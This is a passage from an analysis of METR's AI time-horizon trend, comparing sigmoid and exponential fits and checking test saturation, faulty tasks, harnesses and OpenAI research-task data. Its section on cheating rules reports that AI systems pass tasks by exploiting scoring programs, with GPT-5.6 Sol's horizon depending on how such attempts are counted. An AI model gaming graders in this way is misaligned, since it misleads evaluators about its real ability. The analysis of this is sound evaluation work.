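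The paper gives the inflection date but not the ceiling, which can be estimated from its other numbers. A mean squared error of 27.4 over 15 systems means the squared errors sum to 411, so the curve is within about 20 minutes of every system. It must pass between 74 and 114 minutes at o3's release in April 2025, and between 117 and 157 minutes at GPT-5's in August. At the inflection point in June, the curve is therefore between 74 and 157 minutes. The ceiling is twice that, or between 2.5 and 5.2 hours.

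A ceiling of 3.5 hours and an initial doubling time of 84 days reproduce the fit well. With the inflection on 6 June, that curve gives these horizons:

| System | Measured | Sigmoid with a 3.5-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | less than 0.0001 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 63 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 83 minutes |
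| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 131 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 168 minutes |

The curve fits very well from late 2024 onwards but very badly before 2024. It puts GPT-2's horizon about 15 doublings too low, an error that adds almost nothing to the total in squared minutes but would outweigh every other error on a log scale. The published curve may differ a little from this reconstruction, but any logistic curve that bends so soon after such steep growth will have the same problem. The inflection date of June 2025 therefore depends on a handful of recent systems.

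### Testing the curve on later releases

The first test of the reconstructed curve was Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. METR published that value on 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the preprint's data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve gives 169 minutes for the release date of Opus 4.5 and never exceeds 210. Including Opus 4.5 would have greatly changed the fit, because the 120-minute error gives a squared error of 14,400, which is 35 times the total for the other 15 systems.

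METR's estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon was very uncertain, and the lower end of its interval was below the sigmoid's ceiling, so that system alone did not rule out the sigmoid. The 2026 releases provide stronger evidence. The next table extends the reconstructed sigmoid beyond November 2025, alongside exponentials at METR's three growth rates. The exponentials start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes on the enlarged suite.

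| Forecast | Mid-February 2026 | Early May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid with a 3.5-hour ceiling | 3.1 h | 3.3 h |
| Exponential, doubling in 196 days | 3.9 h | 5.3 h |
| Exponential, doubling in 131 days | 4.6 h | 7.1 h |
| Exponential, doubling in 89 days | 5.7 h | 10.8 h |
| Measured | 12 h (Claude Opus 4.6) | at least 16 h (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The sigmoid's ceiling is too low even after adjusting for the change of suite. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 56% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's by only 7%. With the larger adjustment, the ceiling would be about 5.5 hours. METR's alternative analyses put Opus 4.6 nearer seven or eight hours than 12, which is still above that ceiling.

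The exponentials were also too low, partly because of their starting point, and the slowest of them did only slightly better than the sigmoid. An exponential that starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the enlarged suite and doubles every 89 days reaches about 10 hours in mid-February and 19 hours in early May, close to the measured values. Over a few months, the choice of starting system matters as much as the growth rate.

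The 2026 measurements rule out a sigmoid with a ceiling of a few hours, but not one with a higher ceiling. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 160 hours would be only 7.5% below the exponential at a 12-hour horizon. Each new record rules out only the ceilings below it, so a forecaster could refit the sigmoid with a later inflection point after every release and never be wrong. The claim that growth will follow some sigmoid is not very informative unless the forecaster gives a ceiling or a date.

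### Base capability times reasoning

The second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for a plateau. Ge and colleagues argue that scaling up data and model size drove the early growth until its cost became prohibitive, and that training systems to reason at length, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in late 2024, then took over. They write the horizon as a product:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(t)\big)$$

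Here *b* is the base capability and *r* is the quality of reasoning, which is zero for systems without reasoning training. Both are sigmoid functions of the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ scale their contributions. The two parts multiply because reasoning adds little to a weak base model and a lot to a strong one. When fitted directly to METR's passes and failures, the model puts the inflection point of the base component at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning component at 6 June 2026.

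They support the model with a theorem about a product of *k* sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection and keeps growing until the last, after which it stays within a factor of four of its ceiling. A series of technologies that each level off can therefore sustain rapid growth for a long time, and this growth ends only when no new technology takes over. Modis described a similar cascade of S-curves in products and technologies, where a new curve begins as the old one levels off.

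The growth rate of such a product is roughly proportional to the number of components that have not yet reached their inflection points. With three components and an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time rises to about six months after the first inflection and to about 12 after the second. Growth under the theorem therefore slows in steps, though a short stretch may look exponential. In METR's data so far, however, doubling times are shorter for more recent periods. The fitted model can fit this acceleration because its reasoning term contributes nothing until 2024 and then adds growth.

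The model is hard to test because it has six trend parameters for 15 systems, only about seven of which were trained to reason. The last system without such training is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024. After that date, we can observe base capability only in combination with reasoning, and faster growth in base capability with slower growth in reasoning would produce the same horizons. The inflection of the reasoning component also lies more than six months after the last system in the data, and Castro and colleagues found that kind of date impossible to forecast.

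According to the paper, the model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026. The high horizons of early 2026 are evidence against both projections, since a seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives just over five hours in June. However, they don't show which curve has the right shape. The latest entry in METR's log of updates is dated 8 May 2026, four weeks before the projected inflection, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

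The model implies a rough upper limit. Once both components have passed their inflection points, each can at most double, so the horizon can grow by less than a factor of four. Starting from just over five hours in June 2026, it would stay below about 21 hours. Reliable measurements well above that would contradict the curve as published, even allowing for differences between suites.

The model predicts a plateau only if no further breakthrough adds another component, but its formula doesn't define what counts as a breakthrough. Its defenders could attribute any later growth to a new one, so a fair test would need a definition agreed in advance.

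### Moss's four shapes

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* avoids mismatched losses by fitting every curve to the same passes and failures. Moss gives each system an ability score, which corresponds to the logarithm of its horizon, and models ability over time with four curves. If ability grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially, a power law can make it grow faster or slower than exponentially, and a saturating curve gives it a ceiling.

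Moss compared the four shapes using a leave-one-out score, which leaves out each observation in turn, fits the model to the rest, and sums the log-probabilities the model gives to the omitted observations. The shapes' scores differed by at most about six points on the enlarged suite, and their predicted success rates were about equally accurate. The score tests how well each shape fills gaps in the existing data, so a near tie does not mean that the shapes would forecast equally well.

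The table gives Moss's average dates for reaching one-month tasks, with 95% intervals. At the 80% success threshold, "typical" again refers to tasks of average difficulty and "marginal" to the real mix of difficulties.

| Shape | 50% success | 80%, typical | 80%, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Feb 2029 (Jul 2028 – Oct 2029) | Oct 2030 (Dec 2029 – Oct 2031) |
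| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Feb 2028 (May 2027 – Feb 2029) | Jan 2029 (Dec 2027 – Aug 2030) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Apr 2028 (Aug 2027 – Jun 2029) | Jun 2029 (May 2028 – Feb 2031) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | almost never |

Among the three shapes without a ceiling, the 50% date varies by only ten months. The range widens for longer tasks, reaching 31 months for tasks that take humans 125 years. For the marginal horizon, the 80% date comes 25 months after the 50% date if ability grows linearly and 14 months after if it grows quadratically, because faster growth covers the same ratio between the two horizons in less time. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human task times as known exactly.

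The saturating curve levels off before reaching a one-month horizon in nearly all of its projections. This may partly be due to the low-ceiling bias that Modis and Wagenvoort describe, although they studied standard fits, not Moss's Bayesian method. The result also depends on Moss's prior assumptions about the ceiling.

Moss found that the power law bends upwards and concluded that, at least within that model, the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth. But the saturating curve, which does grow more slowly than an exponential, fits about equally well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data did not move the estimate of that date from the initial assumption.

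In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the analysis omitted systems from before 2024, and guessed that the best fit for the whole period would be an exponential or a power law slightly faster than an exponential. Moss added the older data and found even smaller differences, of at most about three points. The longer series has a kink just before its recent stretch, which is hard to fit with any single smooth curve. A piecewise trend might fit better, but Moss did not try one.

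### What prior beliefs have to supply

When several curve shapes fit equally well, the data don't change the odds between them. As Moss puts it, "Your priors rule here." Based on the dates for 50% success, the chance of reaching one-month tasks by the end of 2028 is about 93% if ability doesn't saturate and the other three shapes are equally likely. Someone who uses all of METR's data and gives the saturating curve a 20% chance should therefore put the probability at about 75%, while someone who uses the same data but gives that curve a 60% chance should put it at about 37%.

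A prior in favour of a ceiling should be based on a specific resource that will run out. Modis requires a forecaster to have good reasons for an S-curve, ideally that the growth feeds on a limited resource. Task length has no natural maximum, so the case for a ceiling has to rest on limits to the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, money or useful training data. The forecaster also has to estimate how long a task systems could manage when those inputs stop growing, because a belief in limits alone is compatible with a ceiling at 20 hours or at 20 years.

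A prior in favour of continued exponential growth also assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving as they have over the past decade, which is how Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast. That assumption would be legitimate on Modis's view of forecasting, since he counts every kind of event that occurred during the historical period as part of the trend. He tells marketers that new products from competitors don't invalidate a forecast if competitors were already launching them while the data accumulated. The introduction of reasoning is one such breakthrough in METR's series, but the horizons of past systems contain very little information about how often research will produce others of that size.

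## Checking whether the test has run out

A ceiling fitted to a series of horizons describes AI progress only if the test could have recorded higher values. Checking this requires knowing how many hard tasks remain, how many tasks are faulty, and how the results change when the tasks or scoring rules change.

The easiest mistake to rule out is reading a gap in the measurements as a plateau. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems, because it can't test them all. In early September 2026 the chart had no point later than May, and METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent systems without a horizon. A level record over such a period shows only that METR published nothing new.

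### Too few hard tasks

To measure a system's horizon, a test needs tasks the system fails as well as tasks it passes. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and another 26 take between 8 and 16 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

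To see how much a single task can matter, suppose a system's horizon depended only on its results on five 20-hour tasks, with the slope fixed at 0.85.

| Tasks passed | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3.9 h |
| 2 of 5 | 12 h |
| 3 of 5 | 32 h |
| 4 of 5 | 102 h |
| 5 of 5 | no upper limit |

Each additional pass roughly triples the horizon. METR's actual fit is steadier because it also uses nearly 200 tasks shorter than eight hours, but passes on those tasks mainly rule out a short horizon and do little to narrow down its length.

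METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, is lopsided for this reason. The lower end is a factor of 1.9 below METR's minimum estimate of 16 hours, and the upper end is a factor of 3.4 above it. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at a four-month doubling time, and it lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so the comparison between them is better than the overlap suggests, but the 50% horizons alone are still weak evidence of growth between the two.

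When a test runs out of hard tasks, a plain score levels off, but the 50% horizon becomes unstable. Near the top, doubling the horizon from 60 hours to 120 adds only about 1.8 points to the score, or four tasks out of 228, so four lucky passes would double the measured horizon.

The errors also tend to push the record up, because readers follow the longest horizon so far and an overestimate is more likely to set a record than an underestimate. If METR measures two equally capable systems, each with an independent error of up to a factor of two (at 95% confidence), the higher estimate will typically be about 20% too high. With errors of up to a factor of 3.4, it will be about 40% too high. Noisy task lengths and odd failures on very short tasks also flatten the fitted curve, which adds to the overestimate.

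The 80% horizon is less affected by the test running out of long tasks. For Mythos Preview it is about three hours, and the suite has 31 tasks more than twice that long. At a four-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would take about nine more months to reach 16 hours. Its rise since Opus 4.6 is therefore better evidence of continued progress than the 50% estimate, although both come from the same fitted curve.

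An inflated 50% value can thus widen the gap between the two horizons even when the 80% value is accurate. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* relayed a suspicion that the recent 50% values were inflated, since they had grown much faster than the historical rate. Another replied that some METR staff took the same view of Opus 4.6 and other recent systems. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

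Another sign that the test has run out is that different methods of analysis disagree. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the results become more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturates. If several reasonable fits agree on the older systems but diverge on the newest, the data no longer determine the newest systems' time horizons. In a real slowdown, all the fits should bend at about the same date.

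A slowdown would also make the odds of success rise more slowly at task lengths where the suite still has plenty of tasks and the leading systems still fail many of them. The 80% horizon stalled in late 2025 at around 30 minutes, far below the longest tasks, so the suite had not run out of tasks at that length. A shortage of long tasks could have contributed to the stall only indirectly, by making the fitted curve too flat.

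### Long tasks with estimated times

METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The original suite had measured times for six of its 14 tasks of that length. The other times, which set the tasks' positions on the horizontal axis, are estimates, and a systematic error in them can bend the trend by itself.

A bend in the curve is suspect when it appears at task lengths where completion times are estimated rather than measured. Suppose a system's true horizon rises from four hours to 16, which is two doublings. If the estimated times for the long tasks are all half the true values, the chart shows a rise from four hours to eight, and growth appears to slow to one doubling over the same period. If the estimates are all twice the true values, the chart shows a rise to 32 hours, and growth appears to accelerate.

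*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, tested how uncertainty in human task times affects the horizons and their trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AI wrote practically all of the analysis code, so a second check would be useful, but the small change in doubling times makes sense because an error common to all tasks does not affect them.

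The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for the long tasks are too short relative to those for the short tasks, and the chart understates growth. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data that would settle this.

### Changing the tasks

Adding harder tasks is the most direct way to tell a saturated test from a slowdown in AI progress, but METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 in January 2026 shows how hard it is to make that comparison cleanly.

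METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-measured 14 of its 33 systems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has no new value in that release, so the 173 minutes METR lists for it come from the original suite. The systems below have values on both suites.

| System | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
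| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The estimates for early systems fell and those for recent ones rose, which makes the trend line steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for systems since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for systems since 2024. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid, but the doubling time is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the early part of that trend could not change.

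Some of the difference might come from the choice of systems, since METR re-measured fewer than half of them. Measuring between the same two systems on both suites removes that possibility. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 172 days on the original suite and 151 days on the enlarged one.

The most recent step, from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, moved in the opposite direction. The horizon's doubling time was about 100 days on the original suite and 188 days on the enlarged one. A reader who looked only at those two systems would have seen the growth rate fall by almost half because METR changed the tasks.

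The new suite lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The estimate rose by only 11%, although METR had doubled the number of long tasks, so the original suite does not seem to have been limiting it. GPT-5's estimate rose much more, even though its horizon is shorter. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would explain changes at lengths where the old suite still had enough tasks.

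Adding longer tasks is informative only if the tester measures the same systems on both suites. All the new doubling times for 2023 onwards lie within or close to the old range of uncertainty. But METR notes that this range describes the results to expect from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites have most of their tasks in common.

METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer results for public systems. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

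If those figures are right, growth continued after METR added longer tasks, as expected if the old suite had run out while AI systems were still improving. But the figures are second-hand, and Faisal adds that most human times in the new suite are estimates. The 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days on Time Horizon 1.1, but this doesn't establish a slowdown because the tasks, the systems and the dates all changed.

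### Faulty tasks

A test can also stop registering progress while many of its tasks remain unsolved, if those tasks have no solution that the scoring program will accept. Suppose a share *f* of the tasks is faulty in this way and a system's success rate on the sound tasks is *p*. Its score is

$$s = (1-f)\,p$$

Faulty tasks thus act like a reliability ceiling of 1 − *f*. To score 80% when 10% of tasks are faulty, a system has to pass 89% of the sound tasks, and when 20% are faulty, it has to pass every sound task. The next table shows how long faulty tasks delay a score from reaching each threshold, assuming a slope of 0.85 and a horizon that doubles every four months.

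| Share of faulty tasks | Delay in reaching 50% | Delay in reaching 80% | Delay in reaching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 months | 0.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 0.7 months | 2.0 months | never reached |
| 10% | 1.5 months | 4.7 months | never reached |
| 15% | 2.4 months | 9.4 months | never reached |
| 20% | 3.5 months | never reached | never reached |

Faulty tasks affect high thresholds first because those thresholds allow fewer failures. A few faulty tasks make up a small share of the failures allowed at a 50% threshold, but they can account for all of those allowed at 95%. If a score passes 50% on schedule and then misses the date predicted for 80%, faulty tasks may be the cause.

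Converting scores into odds normally removes the misleading flattening near 100%, but it fails when faulty tasks cap the score below 100%. Suppose the odds of success on the sound tasks quadruple with each new system, raising the score on those tasks from 80% to 94% to 98%. If 10% of all tasks are faulty, the overall scores are 72%, 85% and 89%. The odds calculated from those scores rise by a factor of 2.2 and then by only 1.4, as if progress had slowed sharply. Removing the faulty tasks, or dividing the score by the cap before calculating the odds, corrects this.

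METR's own revision gives an idea of how common faults are. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that were easy to pass by exploiting the scoring. Such faults can raise a score as well as lower it, so the cap can't be calculated from the number of repaired tasks.

OpenAI found a larger problem when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs on which a program tests each proposed repair. It examined 138 bugs that its systems often failed to fix and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 bugs make up 16% of the set. If no system could pass their tests, scores would stop at about 84% however much the systems improved.

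The actual cap is harder to determine. OpenAI also found that leading systems had been trained on some of the problems, and a system that reproduces the original fix may pass a test that would reject another correct one. The flaws therefore lower scores while the leaked solutions raise them. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Newer tests need audits too, and OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding problems, in 2026.

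FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems from Epoch AI, first had errors in its problems and then became too easy. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 corrected problems in the hardest tier, then solved the last one that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Errors could have caused a plateau in scores on the uncorrected problems, and a plateau on the corrected set would now occur because there is nothing left to solve.

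When tasks are faulty, weak and strong systems fail the same ones on every attempt while success on other tasks keeps rising, and a reviewer who reads the attempts finds correct solutions marked as failures. If capability growth is slowing instead, the remaining failures should include many sound tasks that people have completed. OpenAI audited only the failures, which is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict but would miss tasks that systems pass without solving.

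### Cheating rules and harnesses

An AI system can pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such attempts with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the scores. The rule they use can affect the results more than a year of AI progress does.

METR's June 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures must give the lowest value, leaving them out a middle value, and counting them as successes the highest. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which would take about 18 months at a four-month doubling time. METR did not consider the figures robust.

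The 11.3-hour figure would look like a decline from Mythos Preview's minimum of 16 hours, and the 71-hour figure would look like a leap. None of the three figures is simply correct. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a system's ability, because the system might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the system credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out changes the mix of tasks if systems cheat more often on hard ones.

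A fixed rule for scoring cheating would mostly shift the level of the chart if all systems cheated equally often, but it changes the trend if cheating becomes more common. Scoring every cheat as a failure could then produce a flat stretch even while systems became more capable, and scoring every cheat as a success could hide a real slowdown. Reporting the horizon under each rule shows whether an apparent bend depends on the scoring rule.

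The harness, the software through which a system acts on the test, can have an effect of similar size. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to the system as it works. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference cannot be progress over time. The test is saturated with the second harness but still has 37 points of room for improvement with the standard one.

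ARC Prize treats the standard score as the one to compare across systems. That is right for a trend, because changing the harness between two systems could create a jump or a bend in the curve. A forecaster who wants to know what a system can do with the best available support would still want the higher score, but would need comparable scores for earlier systems to fit a trend.

METR faced a smaller version of this problem when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five systems on the original tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78 and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different scores, and both scored higher in Vivaria. METR also tested three systems in both frameworks on the enlarged suite, and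 no system's horizon differed by more than three minutes. The move therefore explains little of the change in the trend.

Limits on computing can also cut off long attempts. METR caps time and tokens (the units of text that a system reads and writes) and checks whether each system had enough. A cap that is generous for a two-hour task may be too small for a 20-hour one. If raising the cap increases success on long tasks, the flat stretch came from the set-up. If more tokens make no difference and newer systems still fail the same sound tasks as often as older ones, a slowdown becomes more likely.

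### Results and readings

The table sets out what each check would find in the two cases, with the evidence from 2026.

| Check | If the test is the cause | If progress has slowed | 2026 result and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing systems | No new measurements during the flat stretch | New leading systems score no higher | METR's chart had no points from May to early September, so a level record then shows nothing |
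| Hard tasks remaining | 50% horizon jumps and its interval widens upwards | Growth falters at lengths with many unsolved tasks | Five tasks of 16 hours or more; Mythos Preview's interval is 8.5–55 h, which points to saturation at 50% |
| 80% horizon | Keeps rising within the suite | Flattens along with the 50% horizon | Rose to about three hours, which points away from a slowdown in the spring |
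| Human times | Bend lies where estimates replace measurements | Bend survives new measurements | Five of 31 long tasks have measured times, so a bend above eight hours would be ambiguous |
| New tasks | Growth recovers on harder tasks | Same systems show the same bend | Doubling time since 2023 went from 165 to 131 days; reported growth continued in November |
| Faulty tasks | Score stops below 100% and rises after repairs | Failures remain on sound tasks | OpenAI found flawed tests in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, so a plateau there is weak evidence |
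| Cheating rule | Bend appears under one rule only | Bend appears under every rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3, 71 or over 270 h, too uncertain to extend the trend |
| Harness and limits | Score jumps with another harness or a higher cap | Score stays flat under every set-up | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so only scores from one harness can form a trend |

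## Checking an apparent bend against other measurements

A slowdown in AI progress would affect every test the systems take, so measurements with different tasks and ceilings should all start rising more slowly at about the same date. If the tests are instead saturating because they have no harder tasks left, each curve should bend as it nears its own limit, and the dates will differ.

The dates when two charts flatten are informative only if the ceilings of their task suites are far enough apart. The longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours, and the longest in the cyber suite of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes 12. At a four-month doubling time, a horizon grows from 12 hours to 30 in a little over five months. Both charts could therefore flatten within half a year of each other even if the systems kept improving at the same rate.

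### When agreement is weak evidence

The values on Epoch AI's page of METR horizons can't confirm METR's trend, because Epoch AI takes them directly from METR. A reanalysis of METR's data can show that the result holds under a different method, but any fault in the tasks or the human completion times will affect the reanalysis too.

Even benchmarks with different tasks tend to rank AI systems in a similar order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the systems in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. This could be because a broad ability affects most scores, or because developers train their systems for the same kinds of benchmark. Rank correlations also ignore how far apart the systems are, so two benchmarks could agree perfectly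 on the order even if only one showed growth slowing.

The most useful comparison is with a test that has its own tasks and its own measurements of how long people take to do them. Few companies build leading systems, so the test will still share systems with METR's chart, and a single unusual release can raise both series at once.

### Cyber tasks at 80% success

AISI, a government body that tests leading AI systems, has such a series. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses, such as reverse engineering a program. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports horizons at 80% success, including 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

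In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies a horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Leaving out any one system gave newer estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

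The size of that jump is hard to measure because the suite has few tasks that were still difficult for the two systems. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. If the next system looks no better on these tasks, the most likely reason will be that the suite has no harder ones.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. The limit keeps the systems comparable, and without it success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. But AISI found that recent systems gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a fixed limit lowers the newest systems' results most and makes growth look slower than it would with more tokens.

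AISI's two harder tests are simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a system has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no system had completed before, in three of ten. Two ranges are too few for a trend, but these results show progress that the shorter tasks could no longer measure.

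AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's 80% horizons, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. It was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The doubling time between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 was much longer, at roughly seven months, mainly because it left out the rapid rise before o3. With the earlier start, the stall of late 2025 hardly affects the rate, and the rate doesn't depend on the jump in May.

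The 80% horizon shows no sign of having fallen behind expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of specialists and practised forecasters gave medians of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026. Mythos Preview's reported 3 hours 6 minutes was already in that range in early May. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon would reach about 11 hours by the end of the year. The comparison shows that the panel expected slower growth, but not whether growth will continue.

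### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AISI and METR both use tasks written for tests. OpenAI has published success rates for the work its own researchers give to coding agents, and these rates suggest a much less favourable trend. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated from OpenAI's chart that the 80% horizon on this work was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. July's results were close to the average for the whole period. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time.

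The chart comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes and points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It reports that success rates generally rose from January to July across several task-length bands.

That rise is compatible with Naam's flat horizon, because success can improve on tasks of several hours while staying the same on tasks of a few minutes. OpenAI's success rates also include work in which a person stepped in, while Naam counted only unaided successes. A person stepped in on over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

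But the chart is too coarse to show that the 80% horizon stood still. If the horizon had doubled every four months, it would have grown about 1.7 times from April to July, from 15 minutes to roughly 25. With a slope of about 0.66, success on 15-minute tasks would have been about 85% in July instead of 80%. A modest change in what researchers asked for could keep a five-point gain from appearing in the chart.

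The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives two pairs of unaided success rates. If we treat the tasks in each band as having the length of its geometric midpoint (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours), we can draw METR's success curve through two points for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
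| Implied slope β | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months while the 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, as happens when β falls. The October value for the 80% horizon also matches the 16 minutes Naam gives in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, after adjusting OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes, from data for a single period. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

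The two-point calculation is very sensitive to small changes in the data at the 80% threshold, because the success rates in both bands are far from 80%. If agents had completed 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than double the original result, even though the agents had done worse. If both months shared one slope, the 50% and 80% horizons would each have grown about fourfold. Naam's estimate deserves more weight than this check because OpenAI's charts also cover shorter tasks.

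Changes in the mix of tasks are the larger problem. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. Suppose researchers gave agents only monitoring and serving-code tasks. If monitoring rose from 20% of requests to 40%, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents.

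OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the systems improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The September figures suggest shifts toward both easier and harder work. Monitoring and technical help, which agents do well, had grown notably since January. Researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which is probably harder than routine work of the same length. The data therefore can't show whether the agents' ability at 80% success grew slowly or the short tasks became harder.

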